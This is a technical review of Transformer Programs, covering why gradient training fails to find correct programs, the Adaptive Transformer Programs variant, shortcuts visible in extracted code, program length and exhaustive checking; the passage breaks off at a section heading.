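Gao and colleagues measured how much their restriction worsened performance on language modelling. No such figure is available for RASP-style restrictions. Friedman, Lai-Dang, Sochirca, Oosterlaar, Lee and their colleagues report no restricted model at the scale of a language model, and none of their models learned to predict the next word of ordinary text. The entity-recognition program, one of the largest applications to real text, has two layers with eight heads each. Sah's compiled arithmetic runs inside language models with billions of parameters, but a person designed that computation.

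Lai-Dang and colleagues list scaling to larger models among the open problems. One possible reason is the layout of the residual stream, in which every categorical head adds k columns. With four word variables and k = 64, a Transformer Program the shape of the smallest GPT-2 model (12 layers of 12 heads) would need 9,472 columns for its attention heads and word variables alone. GPT-2 uses only 768 because its heads share the space. By the last layer, each gate in the restricted model would have to select one of 136 variables, and the training method already performs poorly with far fewer.

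## Experiments on why training fails and what improves it

A two-layer program with one head per layer is enough to reverse a sequence, but training fails to find one for 16-token inputs. Friedman and colleagues investigated this failure by hand-coding parts of a correct program into the network and training the rest.

### Setting parts of a reversal program by hand

Their program finds the input's length from the end marker instead of averaging over all positions:

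```
length = position of the end marker              # first head
target = length - positions                      # lookup table
output = token at the position given by target   # second head
```

For "draw", the letters are at positions 1 to 4 and the end marker is at position 5. `length` is therefore 5 at every position, `target` is 4, 3, 2 and 1 at the four letters, and the second head copies "w", "a", "r" and "d".

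Friedman and colleagues set some gates and predicate matrices to the values that encode this program and started the others at random. The lookup table's contents and the classifier weights started at random in every run. Training lasted 100 epochs and could change every part. The figures are token accuracies of the extracted programs for three random starts. The last column shows the number of possible settings of the random part, assuming one head and one lookup table per layer.

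| Part that started at random | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Possible settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 23.2 | 23.6 | 24.1 | – |
| None of the gates or predicates | 99.9 | 99.9 | 80.8 | – |
| First head's gates | 35.5 | 44.1 | 41.8 | 8 |
| First head's predicate | 99.1 | 83.9 | 78.2 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Lookup table's gates | 95.1 | 94.1 | 95.3 | 9 |
| Second head's gates | 17.1 | 13.7 | 20.2 | 64 |
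| Second head's predicate | 37.9 | 40.3 | 18.5 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

With the gates and predicates in place, two of the three runs were almost perfect, so the network is large enough to hold a correct program. Training can also fill in the lookup table and the classifier unaided, and it usually still works when it has to find the table's inputs as well, but it can't reliably find the attention.

Friedman and colleagues concluded that the model fails to learn the solution if even one attention component starts at random. But in their own results, the three runs that started with a random predicate in the first head did about as well as those that started with every component set to the solution.

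The parts that are hard to train are probably those whose choices depend most on other choices. The number of options doesn't explain the difficulty. The first head's gates have only eight settings and its predicate has about 10¹⁹, yet training fails to find the gates. Every row of the first predicate has the same correct entry, the end marker, and correcting one row immediately gives some positions the right length. The second predicate, however, has to match the arbitrary category labels that the lookup table produces, so if both start at random, each has to adapt while the other is still changing.

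Each row has only three runs, and a setting that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. The run that ended at 80.8 per cent began with the correct attention, but the published figures don't show whether training moved it away from that attention or never completed the lookup table. Friedman and colleagues report accuracy only after extraction, so the figures also don't show whether the failed runs ever had an accurate soft model.

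### Local optima in a simpler problem

Friedman and colleagues suspect that the attention layers get stuck in local optima, settings that no small change improves even though a better setting exists. In *TerpreT*, Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016) worked out how this happens in a problem simple enough to analyse by hand. TerpreT is a language for describing program-learning problems so that gradient descent and other search methods can work on the same problem.

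The parity chain example has K variables arranged in a ring, each either 0 or 1. The first is known to be 0, and the data show that neighbouring variables are equal, so they must all be 0. Gradient descent gives each unknown variable a probability p of being 1 and adjusts these probabilities to make the observations more likely, rather than deducing the answer.

Suppose that one stretch of the ring has settled on 0 and another on 1. The variable at the boundary has a 0 on one side and a 1 on the other, so its share of the loss is −log(1 − p) − log p. This is lowest at p = 0.5, so the variable stays there. The next variable has this neighbour at 0.5 on one side and a 1 on the other. Changing it would not affect the loss from the first neighbour and would increase the loss from the second, so it stays at 1. The whole stretch of 1s is wrong, but changing any one variable in it would not lower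 the loss.

Gaunt and colleagues proved that the number of such traps grows exponentially with K. For K = 128 there are more than 10¹⁹. They also measured how often gradient descent found the right answer:

| Percentage of runs that succeed | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 32 | K = 64 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 100 | 53 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 100 tuned settings | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 0 |
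| Average over those settings | 84 | 42 | 21 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The tuned versions add random noise to the gradients and reward spreading probability across the available options early in training, among other changes. Gaunt and colleagues regard the 80 per cent at K = 64 as an anomaly, because the successful runs all followed nearly the same path.

Their method computes with probabilities directly and has no Gumbel noise, so the parity chain doesn't prove that Transformer Programs fail for the same reason. It does show that gradient descent, which adjusts all the choices at once, can fail to find a set of choices that would be easy to make one after another. Reversal is similar in that each head's choice is useful only if the other parts fit it.

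Training succeeds more often when the model has more components than the task needs. When Gaunt and colleagues trained a model to build a NAND gate from simpler logic gates, 36 per cent of random starts succeeded with the minimum of two gates and two wires, and 60 per cent with three of each. A larger model has more correct solutions and fewer places where training can get stuck. This may be why Friedman and colleagues' best small reversal model has three layers of eight heads, far more than the task needs. The extra heads also appear in the extracted program, so anyone reading it has to deal with them.

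### Accuracy lost between the soft model and the program

Lee and colleagues measured the discretisation gap in October 2026 by scoring the networks throughout training and again after extraction.

The addition model whose score dropped from 90.50 to 14.16 per cent when its choices became discrete has four layers with 24 heads each. Both scores come from epoch 71 of 500. The program is scored only on the answer's digits, while the soft model is also scored on the filler symbols after them, so the difference in scoring favours the program.

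If the temperature followed the usual schedule, it was still about 1.3 at that point, so most choices were probably still blends. Lowering it further recovered some of the lost accuracy. The finished model scored 56.12 per cent, four times the early program's score but 34 points below the soft peak. A run from another random start had a lower soft peak but a higher final score, 69.60 per cent. Soft accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which network will produce the best program.

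On the double histogram task, four of five models lost accuracy as their blended choices sharpened, although all five had enough data and capacity to solve the task. Lee and colleagues trained the models on a mixture of examples with more varied counts, and every soft model passed 99.89 per cent sequence accuracy at some point. The final scores were 32.01, 92.10, 77.28, 96.90 and 100 per cent. The fifth model's perfect score shows that this architecture can represent a program that answers the whole test set correctly.

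This suggests a different remedy from the reversal study. Training needs a better search if the soft model never solves the task, but a relaxation that stays closer to the final program if the model solves the task and then loses the solution. Yousefi and colleagues used a straight-through estimator to almost close the gap between the relaxed and final models in logic gate networks, but Lee and colleagues don't report testing one.

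### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang and colleagues changed both the relaxation and the attention heads. Their Adaptive Transformer Programs differ from the original design in three ways.

The first change replaces the Gumbel-softmax with Gumbel-Sparsemax as the temperature falls. Sparsemax turns scores into weights by finding the closest point, in ordinary distance, among all sets of non-negative weights that sum to 1. Unlike softmax, it can give an option a weight of exactly zero. For the earlier draw with noisy scores of 1.2, 1.4 and −0.3, softmax at τ = 1 gives the weights 0.409, 0.500 and 0.091, while Sparsemax gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0. In between, the model mixes the two:

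y = (1 − α) · softmax + α · sparsemax, with α = (τ₁ − τ)/(τ₁ − τ₂)

The mixture starts as pure softmax at temperature τ₁ and becomes pure Sparsemax at the lower temperature τ₂. The aim is to explore many programs early and then settle on one, but training can settle too soon. In the same draw at τ = 0.2, softmax still gives the second-highest-scoring option a weight of 0.27. Sparsemax gives the highest-scoring option all the weight, so this draw produces no gradient for the choice.

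The second change adds a score-based pattern to each categorical head, which can rank the keys instead of only accepting or rejecting them. A gate g between 0 and 1 blends the two patterns:

A = g · A_categorical + (1 − g) · A_score

A small network computes g from the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the categorical pattern and a reference pattern that changes during training. Lai-Dang and colleagues intend the head to rely on the scores when the categorical rule is uncertain.

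The third change is to how numerical heads count matches. An original numerical head in the first layer adds 1 for every match, so its total doesn't show where the matches were. The new version adds a number that depends on the position, so the total also carries some information about location. This could help break ties in frequency ranking.

#### Results and ablation

On small algorithmic tasks, the new design raised the score on double histogram from 66.78 to 91.81 per cent and on frequency ranking from 76.44 to 80.80 per cent. Scores on the other tasks were already close to 100 per cent and hardly changed. The design made little difference on text. The F1 score for named entity recognition fell from 75.8 to 75.1, and accuracy fell slightly on three of the four classification benchmarks.

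The two large gains depend on weak baselines. Friedman and colleagues reported 98.40 per cent on double histogram with the original method, well above the new design's score. Lai-Dang and colleagues list 10,000 training examples for each task, compared with 16,000 in the 2023 study, which may account for part of the difference. On frequency ranking, Sochirca and colleagues reached 82.07 per cent with the original method, also above the new design. Reversal at length 16 looks more promising. The new design scored 83.11 per cent with eight symbols and 59.35 per cent with 16. Sochirca and colleagues' rerun of the original method scored 62.84 and 42.06 per cent, though the two groups didn't use matched settings.

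Lai-Dang and colleagues also tested every combination of the three changes on frequency ranking:

| Sparsemax transition | Gated attention | Position-aware counting | Accuracy (%) | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 76.44 | 1,334 |
| yes | – | – | 73.61 | 920 |
| – | yes | – | 77.34 | 896 |
| – | – | yes | 76.26 | 1,028 |
| yes | yes | – | 78.25 | 850 |
| yes | – | yes | 75.01 | 939 |
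| – | yes | yes | 78.62 | 938 |
| yes | yes | yes | 80.80 | 894 |

The change to the optimiser lowers accuracy by 2.8 points when used alone. It lowers accuracy by an average of 0.2 points across the four pairs of rows that differ only in whether they include it, while gated attention raises accuracy by an average of 3.4 points and position-aware counting by 1.3. The clearest benefit of the optimiser change is that it makes the program shorter.

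Most of the gain comes from a richer kind of attention, so optimisation may not be the main obstacle. But a richer head can also be easier to train, and the table can't separate the two effects. It also gives only one accuracy per row, with no spread over random starts. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on this task differed by up to 1.5 points across five starts of the unmodified method, as much as several of the effects in the table.

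#### Whether the new heads still convert exactly

Gated attention probably does not preserve the exact match between the hard model and the printed code. Lai-Dang and colleagues print extracted heads that contain a predicate and a call to `select_closest`, but no score function or gate. They argue that the gate shapes the code indirectly, by influencing which predicates the model learns. They do not report testing whether the code and the network give the same answers.

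The network and the printed code could give different outputs. Suppose the predicate selects a position that holds "a", the scores are highest at a position that holds "c", and g is 0.4. The network's blend is 0.4 of "a" and 0.6 of "c", which rounds to "c", while the printed code returns "a".

The published formulas suggest that g hardly varies by the end of training. The reference pattern is a mixture of an even spread and the categorical head's pattern, and at the final temperature the even spread makes up only a third of one per cent. If the categorical pattern is sharp by then, the divergence for a head with eight keys is about 0.001, out of a maximum of 0.69. The gate therefore receives almost the same input for every query. If it settles above 0.5 and the final model rounds the blend to one position, the predicate always determines that position and the printed code is right. Otherwise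 the code leaves out part of the computation. Lai-Dang and colleagues don't report the gates' final values.

Position-aware counting causes a separate problem. Friedman and colleagues had warned that learned numerical inputs might make it impossible to print a feed-forward layer as a table. An ordinary count over eight positions has nine possible values, but a sum of eight different position values can have 256, which need not be whole numbers. A second layer of sums would multiply the number of possible values again.

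#### The 2026 reimplementation

Lee and colleagues built their own version of all three changes and tested it on frequency ranking. Mean token accuracy over five random starts fell from 81.78 per cent with the original design to 64.98 per cent with the new one. The new design's best start reached 68.91 per cent, 12 percentage points below the original's worst.

This was not an exact replication. Lee and colleagues also modified the categorical and numerical embeddings, and their models had four layers of 16 heads, whereas Lai-Dang and colleagues searched two or three layers of four or eight heads. The original paper is also hard to follow exactly because its table of training settings omits τ₁ and τ₂, and its appendix reverses the limits of the transition. As the appendix describes it, the model would use Sparsemax above τ₁ and softmax below τ₂, which is nearly the opposite of the method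 in the main text. The low score may therefore reflect differences in implementation, but it shows that the reported gains are not easy to reproduce.

### Depth, temperature cycles and more data

Lee and colleagues' hand-built bracket programs have six layers, but the models they first trained had at most four. So they trained six-layer models with 16 heads and eight lookup tables per layer. For one type of bracket, the models from five random starts reached between 90.15 and 97.55 per cent sequence accuracy, all below the best four-layer model's 98.60 per cent. For two types, four of the five models scored below the best two-layer model's 95.75 per cent, and the fifth reached 96.50 per cent.

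A lack of layers therefore can't be the main reason the bracket programs fall short. The comparison slightly disadvantages the deeper models, because the shallow models' figures are the best from a large search. The six-layer networks also may not be able to represent the hand-built solution, whose lookup tables need suitable inputs and enough categories as well as enough layers.

Other changes to training mostly made things worse. The next table compares mean token accuracy over five random starts, and the last column counts the starts that did better with the change than without it:

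| Change | Task | Without (%) | With (%) | Starts improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position coupling | Addition | 91.61 | 90.87 | 1 of 5 |
| Entropy term, longer training, more data | Addition | 91.61 | 93.03 | 3 of 5 |
| Adaptive design, reimplemented | Frequency ranking | 81.78 | 64.98 | 0 of 5 |
| Three temperature cycles | Frequency ranking | 81.78 | 55.38 | 0 of 5 |
| 50,000 examples instead of 20,000 | Frequency ranking | 81.78 | 69.16 | 0 of 5 |

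Position coupling gives digits with the same place value the same position number, so an attention head can match units with units. It had helped standard transformers add long numbers, but the numbers added here have at most two digits, which leaves little room for improvement.

Adding an entropy term to the loss lets training directly control how evenly a choice is spread over its options. With this term, the two weakest starts improved and the strongest got worse. The models with the term also trained for 500 epochs instead of 250 and had more data, so the average gain of 1.4 points can't be credited to the term itself.

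A cyclic schedule raises the temperature again after each descent, which in principle lets the model move away from a bad choice. But all five starts ended at least 20 points lower than before. Lee and colleagues began the cycles at a temperature of 2 instead of 3 and didn't separate the effect of the schedule from that of the data, so the result is evidence against this combination rather than against cycles in general.

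Most surprisingly, adding more examples of the same kind lowered accuracy by over 12 points, even though the number of epochs stayed the same and the models therefore received more updates. Lee and colleagues don't explain this result, but it makes a simple shortage of examples an unlikely cause of the failure on frequency ranking.

### Changed training examples

Changing which examples the models saw worked better. Lee and colleagues looked at the inputs on which trained programs failed and added more of that kind. The figures are the percentages of whole answers that were right for selected models:

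| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2.73 | 76.30 |
| Addition with hints | 39.66 | 84.22 |
| Frequency ranking | 16.45 | 57.60 |
| Double histogram | 97.45 | 100.00 |

The new mixture of addition examples controls how often each combination of number lengths occurs. In 55 per cent of the examples, both numbers have two digits, in 25 per cent both have one digit, and the rest have one number of each length. With the same numbers of layers, heads and lookup tables, sequence accuracy rose from 2.73 to 58.48 per cent. It then rose to 76.30 per cent when the heads per layer were increased from 16 to 24, the lookup tables were increased from two to eight, and the training run was shortened.

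Even the first step changed several things at once. The new runs requested 50,000 examples instead of 20,000, and the cardinality of the variables rose from 13 to 16. Training and test examples could also overlap, because only 12,100 different inputs of this size exist, including those with leading zeros, and 50,000 random draws cover most of them. A program that gets about a quarter of its test sums wrong is therefore probably failing on many sums it saw in training, which is a failure to fit the data rather than to generalise.

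The frequency-ranking result is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues aimed to have at least three symbols tie for the highest count in 40 per cent of examples, because many earlier errors involved ties. They also raised the number of examples to 100,000, used a different random start and tested on a mixture with more ties. The 57.60 per cent figure comes from the soft model, not the extracted program, so this row doesn't show how much the readable code improved.

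On double histogram, the five models trained on the altered mixture had final scores from 32.01 to 100 per cent. The best score was higher than in the original runs, but the worst was no better than the original worst of 32.0 per cent. The better examples did not stop the losses in accuracy during annealing.

Targeted training examples can increase errors. Retraining on larger counts removed every known histogram error in all five random starts, but a similar approach made sorting less accurate. Lee and colleagues tried six training mixtures that emphasised the inputs on which sorting had failed. The average number of wrongly sorted inputs was 11.0 with ordinary data and between 11.6 and 229.8 with the mixtures. The researchers traced part of the problem to repeated difficult examples, which had displaced other inputs from the training set. One of about 30 retrained models sorted every input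 correctly.

### Solvers and supervised steps

A constraint solver is an alternative to gradient descent for finding a program. It treats the unknown parts of the program as variables, turns each example into a condition on them, and searches for values that satisfy all the conditions. The values are discrete from the start, so nothing is lost by rounding them at the end.

Gaunt and colleagues compared gradient descent with three other methods on 12 small tasks, including Turing machines, logic circuits and short programs with loops. Sketch, a system that fills gaps in partly written programs, solved all 12 within four hours per task. A general-purpose logic solver and an integer programming solver each solved eight. Gradient descent solved six, and on one of these only 5 per cent of runs succeeded even with the best settings. The logic solver took 1.9 seconds to find a circuit that adds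 two bits and a carry, while all 2,400 runs of gradient descent failed on the same task. With five times as many epochs, three of another 2,400 runs succeeded.

These failures seem to have more to do with how the choices depend on one another, as in the reversal study, than with how many choices there are. The two-bit adder, another task on which gradient descent always failed, has about 10²² possible circuits. The small in-context learning model that Friedman and colleagues trained successfully has about as many possible programs, so the size of the search space doesn't account for the failures.

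Solvers would still be hard to use for Transformer Programs. Gaunt and colleagues specified each task with five to 16 error-free examples and found that more constraints generally made the solvers slower. A Transformer Program learns from 16,000 examples and has a classifier with real-valued weights. In text data, some labels are wrong or ambiguous, so there may be no program that satisfies every example, but gradient descent can still find a program that is right most of the time.

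Another approach keeps gradient descent but gives it more information. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained networks to run classic graph algorithms, such as finding the shortest path between two points. Their design resembles a Transformer Program in that it uses hard attention, limits every node and edge of the graph to a fixed number of states, and trains with a Gumbel-softmax whose temperature falls from 3.0 to 0.01. Unlike Transformer Program training, theirs supplied the correct state after every step of the algorithm and started each step from the correct previous state instead of the network's own.

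With this help, the networks scored 100 per cent on all six algorithms, even on graphs of 1,600 nodes, after training on graphs of at most 16. On breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node, the better of two ordinary networks got 98.5 per cent of the nodes right at the larger size but did not get any graph entirely right. The trained networks have few possible states, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could also check every possible transition and show that the networks are correct on graphs of any size.

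The same annealing schedule that loses accuracy in Transformer Programs can therefore produce perfect discrete models. The attention heads were not given the correct neighbour to select, but learned it from the supervised states. Here each step is corrected separately, whereas in reversal the first head learns only from errors in the final output, after two further operations have used its result. The comparison is indirect because the two designs differ in other ways. Supervising every step also requires knowing the algorithm beforehand, so it cannot be used to discover how to solve a new task.

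Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried training without the intermediate states only on breadth-first search, one of the easiest cases. They varied the graph sizes, the number of states, the temperature schedule and the length of training, but no model reached a perfect validation score. The best models used their k states to label nodes by distance from the start, and most of their correct answers were for nodes within distance k. They thought that enough states might make a perfect validation score possible, but the resulting method would still fail at distances larger than those in the training data.

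## What reading the extracted code reveals

A trained program's code can show how it reaches its answers, which accuracy figures don't. Researchers have read a few very small Transformer Programs almost completely, such as the one for in-context learning. For larger programs, they have published readings of selected parts, several of which are shortcuts that suit the training data.

### Sorting by typical position

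Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program with two layers of four heads each, which gets more than 99 per cent of symbols right. It takes about 300 lines of Python, not counting the classifier weights. The inputs are lists of up to six numbers from 0 to 4, with a marker at each end. One head in the first layer follows a rule in which the position alone determines the number it searches for:

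| Position | Number searched for |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 |

At positions 1 and 2 the head searches the whole list for a 1, and at positions 3 to 6 it searches for a 4. If the number is in the list, the head copies it and the classifier raises its score as the answer. For the list 2, 4, 0, 1, 3, 4, the head copies 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 4. The correct answer is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, so the head is right at three of the six positions.

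The rule works as a guess because small numbers usually end up near the front of a sorted list and large ones near the back. It never compares two numbers, and the guess is much better at some positions than at others. If a list of six random numbers contains a 4, the sorted list always has a 4 in sixth place, but has one in fifth place only 47 per cent of the time and in third place only 2 per cent. Other parts of the program therefore nearly always have to outweigh this head at position 3 of a full-length list.

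Friedman and colleagues found a more elaborate mechanism in a sorting program by stepping through it with an ordinary code debugger. A second-layer head reads the output of a first-layer head, and together the two heads move a token from an early position to later ones and a token from a late position to earlier ones. A lookup table could then compare tokens that started far apart, but Friedman and colleagues report only how the tokens move. They describe the learned solutions across all the algorithmic tasks as a mixture of "brittle heuristics and sensible strategies".

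Many heads rely on position instead of content. Friedman and colleagues' conference slides list what the heads read in programs with three layers of eight heads, trained on the algorithmic tasks. In the first layer, 79 per cent of the categorical heads used position as the query and 83 per cent used it as the key. If a head uses position for both, it copies from a fixed place regardless of the input tokens. Position was still the most common key in the third layer, at 54 per cent, although 58 per cent of the heads there copied values that earlier heads had written.

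### A circuit for mismatched brackets

The program for two types of bracket contains a part that is easier to recognise as a sensible method. It detects an opening bracket followed immediately by a closing bracket of the wrong type, in three steps:

1. A first-layer head copies the previous token to each position.
2. A lookup table marks the pairs "(}" and "{)" with category 13.
3. A second-layer head searches for a 13 and copies it to later positions.

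In "({)()", the third bracket is the first error. The first-layer head copies "{" to position 3, where the current token is ")", so the lookup table returns 13. At positions 4 and 5, the second-layer head attends to this 13 and copies it. Those positions must also have the label "invalid", which the classifier can determine from the copied category.

The code also has an odd exception at position 3, where the second-layer head searches for category 4, which covers harmless pairs such as "))", instead of category 13. If a string starts with "(}", this head doesn't pass the error on to position 3, so another part of the program has to catch it there. A summary such as "the head looks for earlier errors" would omit this exception.

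The circuit only checks neighbouring brackets, so it can't distinguish the valid string "{()}" from the invalid "(()}". Both end in ")}" and neither contains a forbidden pair. But neighbouring errors are common in the data. Half the examples are completely random strings, and about 89 per cent of random strings of 15 brackets contain "(}" or "{)". A program can therefore label many invalid strings correctly without matching each closing bracket to the right opening one. The program that Friedman and colleagues extracted labels nearly all strings correctly, so it must also detect errors in other ways, but Friedman and colleagues explain only this circuit.

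### Shortcuts in news text and questions

Friedman and colleagues examined how the entity-recognition program distinguishes locations from organisations, which it often confuses. They ranked the features by the difference between the classifier's weights for the two labels. Many of the top features describe the word itself, so the program depends heavily on which names appeared in its training data. Others give the word's position in the sentence or information copied from neighbouring words.

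One head copies the category of the previous word. If that category is the one containing "at" and "In", the score for a location goes up. This is a reasonable clue, since a city's name in a sports report can mean either the place or its team, and "at" usually comes before the place. But the same category also contains "Saturday" and "match", so this head raises the location score as much for "Saturday Leeds" as for "at Leeds", and only other features can separate the two. Readers can predict this mistake from the embedding table, which lists all the words that share a category.

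The question classifier has a shortcut based on word order. Friedman and colleagues looked at a question that begins "how many people" and asks for a number. Every word contributes to the result, including "world" later in the question. The own features of "world" favour the label "location", but the attention heads add features that favour "number".

One of these heads uses a category of the current word to select the position it attends to. Of the 16 possible categories, seven select position 1, six select position 4, two select position 5 and one selects position 2. The head then copies a category from that position. In this question it copies category 7, which contains "how", "when", "year", "time" and "date", and the classifier treats it as evidence for a number. The head copies from positions where English questions often have an informative word, rather than searching for a question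 word.

This suggests the head can go wrong in two ways. It may miss "how" in a question that begins "In the whole world how many people", because the word is at position 5 and only two of the 16 categories send the head there. Category 7 also contains "are", "for" and "there", so any of these words in fourth place can push the classifier towards a number. Friedman and colleagues don't report testing reworded questions, and other heads may compensate, so these are only predictions about this head's contribution.

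### A correct count and a wrong answer

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues used the code to explain an error in frequency ranking. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1.

The relevant numerical head counts the 4s for positions 1 and 2. It returns four at both, which is correct. At the second position, the classifier's scores for the correct answer and the program's answer were:

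| Contribution | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, answer 3 scores about 0.1 higher than answer 4. For each 4 in the input, the count lowers answer 3's score by about 2.15 and answer 4's by only 0.36. With four 4s, answer 4 gains about 7.1 points on answer 3 and ends up far ahead.

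The weights make more sense at the first position, because a high count of 4s is good evidence that 4 is the most common symbol and should come first. It is also evidence that 4 should not come second. But the head returns the same count at both positions, and the classifier has only one weight per answer for that count, so it gives 4 the same advantage over 3 at both. Another part of the program would have to combine the count with the position to cancel that advantage at the second position, but on this input the other parts favoured 3 by only 0.1 points.

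Lee and colleagues then traced the same input through a program trained on data with more ties, which returned 4, 1, 1. In this program, the corresponding head counts how often each position's own symbol occurs. The symbol at position 2 is a 3, so the head correctly returns two:

| Contribution | Answer 3 | Answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 17.165 | 11.629 |
| The count of 3s | −8.129 | 2.142 |
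| Total | 9.036 | 13.771 |

Once again, a correct count turns the correct answer's lead into a clear loss. Answer 4 was only 0.005 points behind answer 1, so the new program nearly repeated the old mistake. The change in the error can't be attributed to ties alone, because this input has no tie (its counts are four, two and one) and the two programs differ in more than their share of ties.

This trace is more specific than an accuracy score because it locates the error after the counting step. A histogram program had a related fault. It counted seven correctly, but seven was not among its possible answers. The explanation of the ranking error, however, covers only part of the calculation. The original program has 66 categorical and 33 numerical variables by the last layer, so each score is the sum of about a hundred terms. The line "everything except this count" combines nearly all of them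 and may contain other large terms that cancel out. The count can also affect the answer indirectly, through later heads and tables that read it. Lee and colleagues therefore caution that separating the count's term from the total isn't the same as removing the count from the program.

### Program length

The extracted programs are much longer than the ones people write for the same tasks. Weiss and colleagues' RASP program for reversing a string has three lines, while the best learned program has 713 even after the converter shortens it. The first two columns of figures below come from Friedman and colleagues and the last two from Lai-Dang and colleagues.

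| Task | Original, before shortening | Original, after shortening | Original method, rerun | Adaptive design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 1,893 | 713 | 859 | 779 |
| Histogram | 324 | 160 | 199 | 189 |
| Double histogram | 1,309 | 423 | 586 | 513 |
| Sorting | 1,503 | 635 | 945 | 895 |
| Frequency ranking | 1,880 | 666 | 1,334 | 894 |
| Brackets, one type | 9,975 | 892 | 1,297 | 1,086 |
| Brackets, two types | 5,406 | 733 | 1,316 | 1,065 |

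Shortening removes 91 per cent of the program for one type of bracket (Dyck-1) but only about half of the histogram program. One likely reason is that the bracket models use variables with 16 possible values for an input that has only two kinds of bracket and a few markers, which leaves many branches that can never apply. The sorting program that Friedman and colleagues read was about half as long as their best one.

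The two papers count lines differently. Friedman and colleagues count the lines of the Python file, including basic library functions, after an automatic formatter has limited each line to 88 characters. Lai-Dang and colleagues count what they call active components, which are the branches of rules, return statements, calls to attention or aggregation functions, and the steps that calculate the output scores. They apply this definition inconsistently, since a rule with four branches and another with three both count as seven lines in their examples.

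The counting rule can't explain the whole difference between the papers. Counting only active components should give a lower figure than counting every line of the same file, but the rerun figures are higher on all seven tasks. The programs must therefore differ too, perhaps because the rerun used larger models or shortened the code less. The figures are useful only for comparing methods within one paper.

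Lee and colleagues count lines by yet another rule, which includes blank lines, comments and a usage example. Their two frequency-ranking programs have 2,145 and 2,022 lines. Each program has four layers, with 16 heads and eight lookup tables per layer, or 96 learned components in total. None of these line counts includes the classifier's weights. The first program, which has eight possible values per categorical variable and seven possible answers, has nearly 4,000 weights in a separate file.

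Much shorter programs are possible on simpler tasks. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a different restricted model, the Discrete Transformer, and reports total lengths of 22 to 31 lines for one-layer models on three small tasks. These figures don't show that this method would produce a shorter program for sorting or bracket matching.

A shorter program takes less time to read but isn't always easier to understand. Lai-Dang and colleagues compare one rule from each of their double histogram programs. In the original version, the eight positions read from seven different positions, which takes seven branches. The adaptive version needs only four branches because positions 0, 3 and 4 all read from position 7, and positions 1, 2 and 5 all read from position 6. But rearranging the input doesn't change the double histogram of any symbol, so nothing in the task explains why position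 3 should read from position 7.

The adaptive design reduced the question classifier from 5,520 lines to 827, while accuracy fell from 84.2 to 83.6 per cent. Some of that reduction could be misleading, because the printed code omits the new heads' scores and gates, which may affect the classifier's answer.

### Exact code and human understanding

Friedman and colleagues argue that Transformer Programs are easier to interpret than standard transformers because the code describes the model exactly. A reader can follow any value from one part to the next. For complex tasks, they suggest reading the program as a collection of separate features instead of a single algorithm, as in the entity-recognition example. They also concede that learned programs can be "complicated and non-intuitive", and in their conference slides they propose debugging tools for code that is hard to understand.

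An extracted program can be exact without anyone understanding it. Lee and colleagues could follow individual inputs through their two frequency-ranking programs, but they didn't recover the full ranking algorithm of either. Reading each component separately isn't enough, because a count can affect the answer directly and also pass into later operations, and different inputs can follow different branches. Lai-Dang and colleagues also acknowledge that complexity can make programs hard for people to understand, and they call for ways to simplify, summarise or visualise them. Huang and colleagues similarly conclude that "faithful translation alone does not yield interpretability" for programs extracted from standard transformers.

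The extracted code makes it easy to see what one head copies or which terms decided one answer, which is much harder with a standard transformer. But the code doesn't directly show whether a program has learned to sort, or which inputs it will get wrong. To work that out, a reader would need to know how dozens of partial clues combine, and much of that information is in the classifier's weights.

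The published examples probably make the programs look more readable than they are on average. Friedman and colleagues selected the heads they describe and don't report how many of the others are as simple to explain. A fairer test would be to pick heads at random, ask someone to describe what each one does for the task, and check the descriptions on new inputs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ran this kind of test on the weights of sparse transformers.

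No one appears to have published a controlled study of how well people understand Transformer Programs. Such a study could ask readers to predict a program's output or find an error in it, and compare their results with those of people using interpretability tools on a standard transformer. The closest evidence comes from two groups of students at Delft University of Technology who reproduced parts of the original work.

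Oosterlaar and colleagues read the 300-line sorting program and found its logic hard to follow. They also couldn't follow the flow of information in the programs from their own experiments well enough to draw firm conclusions. Sochirca and colleagues found their one-layer program for shifting letters easier to understand, where one head's list of positions is nearly the whole solution. Their second categorical head only separates the start marker from the other positions. They also trained a program to compress repeated letters, turning "aaabcc" into "a3b1c2", which reached 79 per cent accuracy. They describe its heads only in general terms, as finding repetitions and transitions, without tracing an example.

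These are informal reports by a few readers, and Oosterlaar and colleagues say their inexperience with RASP may have contributed to the difficulty. Their experience suggests that exact code can be hard to understand even at 300 lines. It doesn't contradict the narrower claim that a Transformer Program is easier to interpret than a standard transformer, because neither group tried to interpret a standard transformer trained on the same tasks.

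## Checking a program on every allowed input

Even if nobody can follow a program's code, a computer can check its answers on every input up to some length. In Lee and colleagues' histogram task, an input has one to seven symbols, and each symbol is one of six. There are 6 inputs with one symbol, 6² = 36 with two, and so on up to 6⁷ with seven:

6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 + 7,776 + 46,656 + 279,936 = 335,922

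A small model can run on all of these inputs, even if it is a standard transformer, because this test needs only a finite list of inputs. Discrete choices matter more when the model is translated into logic and a solver searches for an error. A standard attention head multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removes some of these products because they make the translation harder to solve. A Transformer Program is easier to translate because its rules are finite lists and its counts are bounded whole numbers.

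### From a trained model to a logical formula

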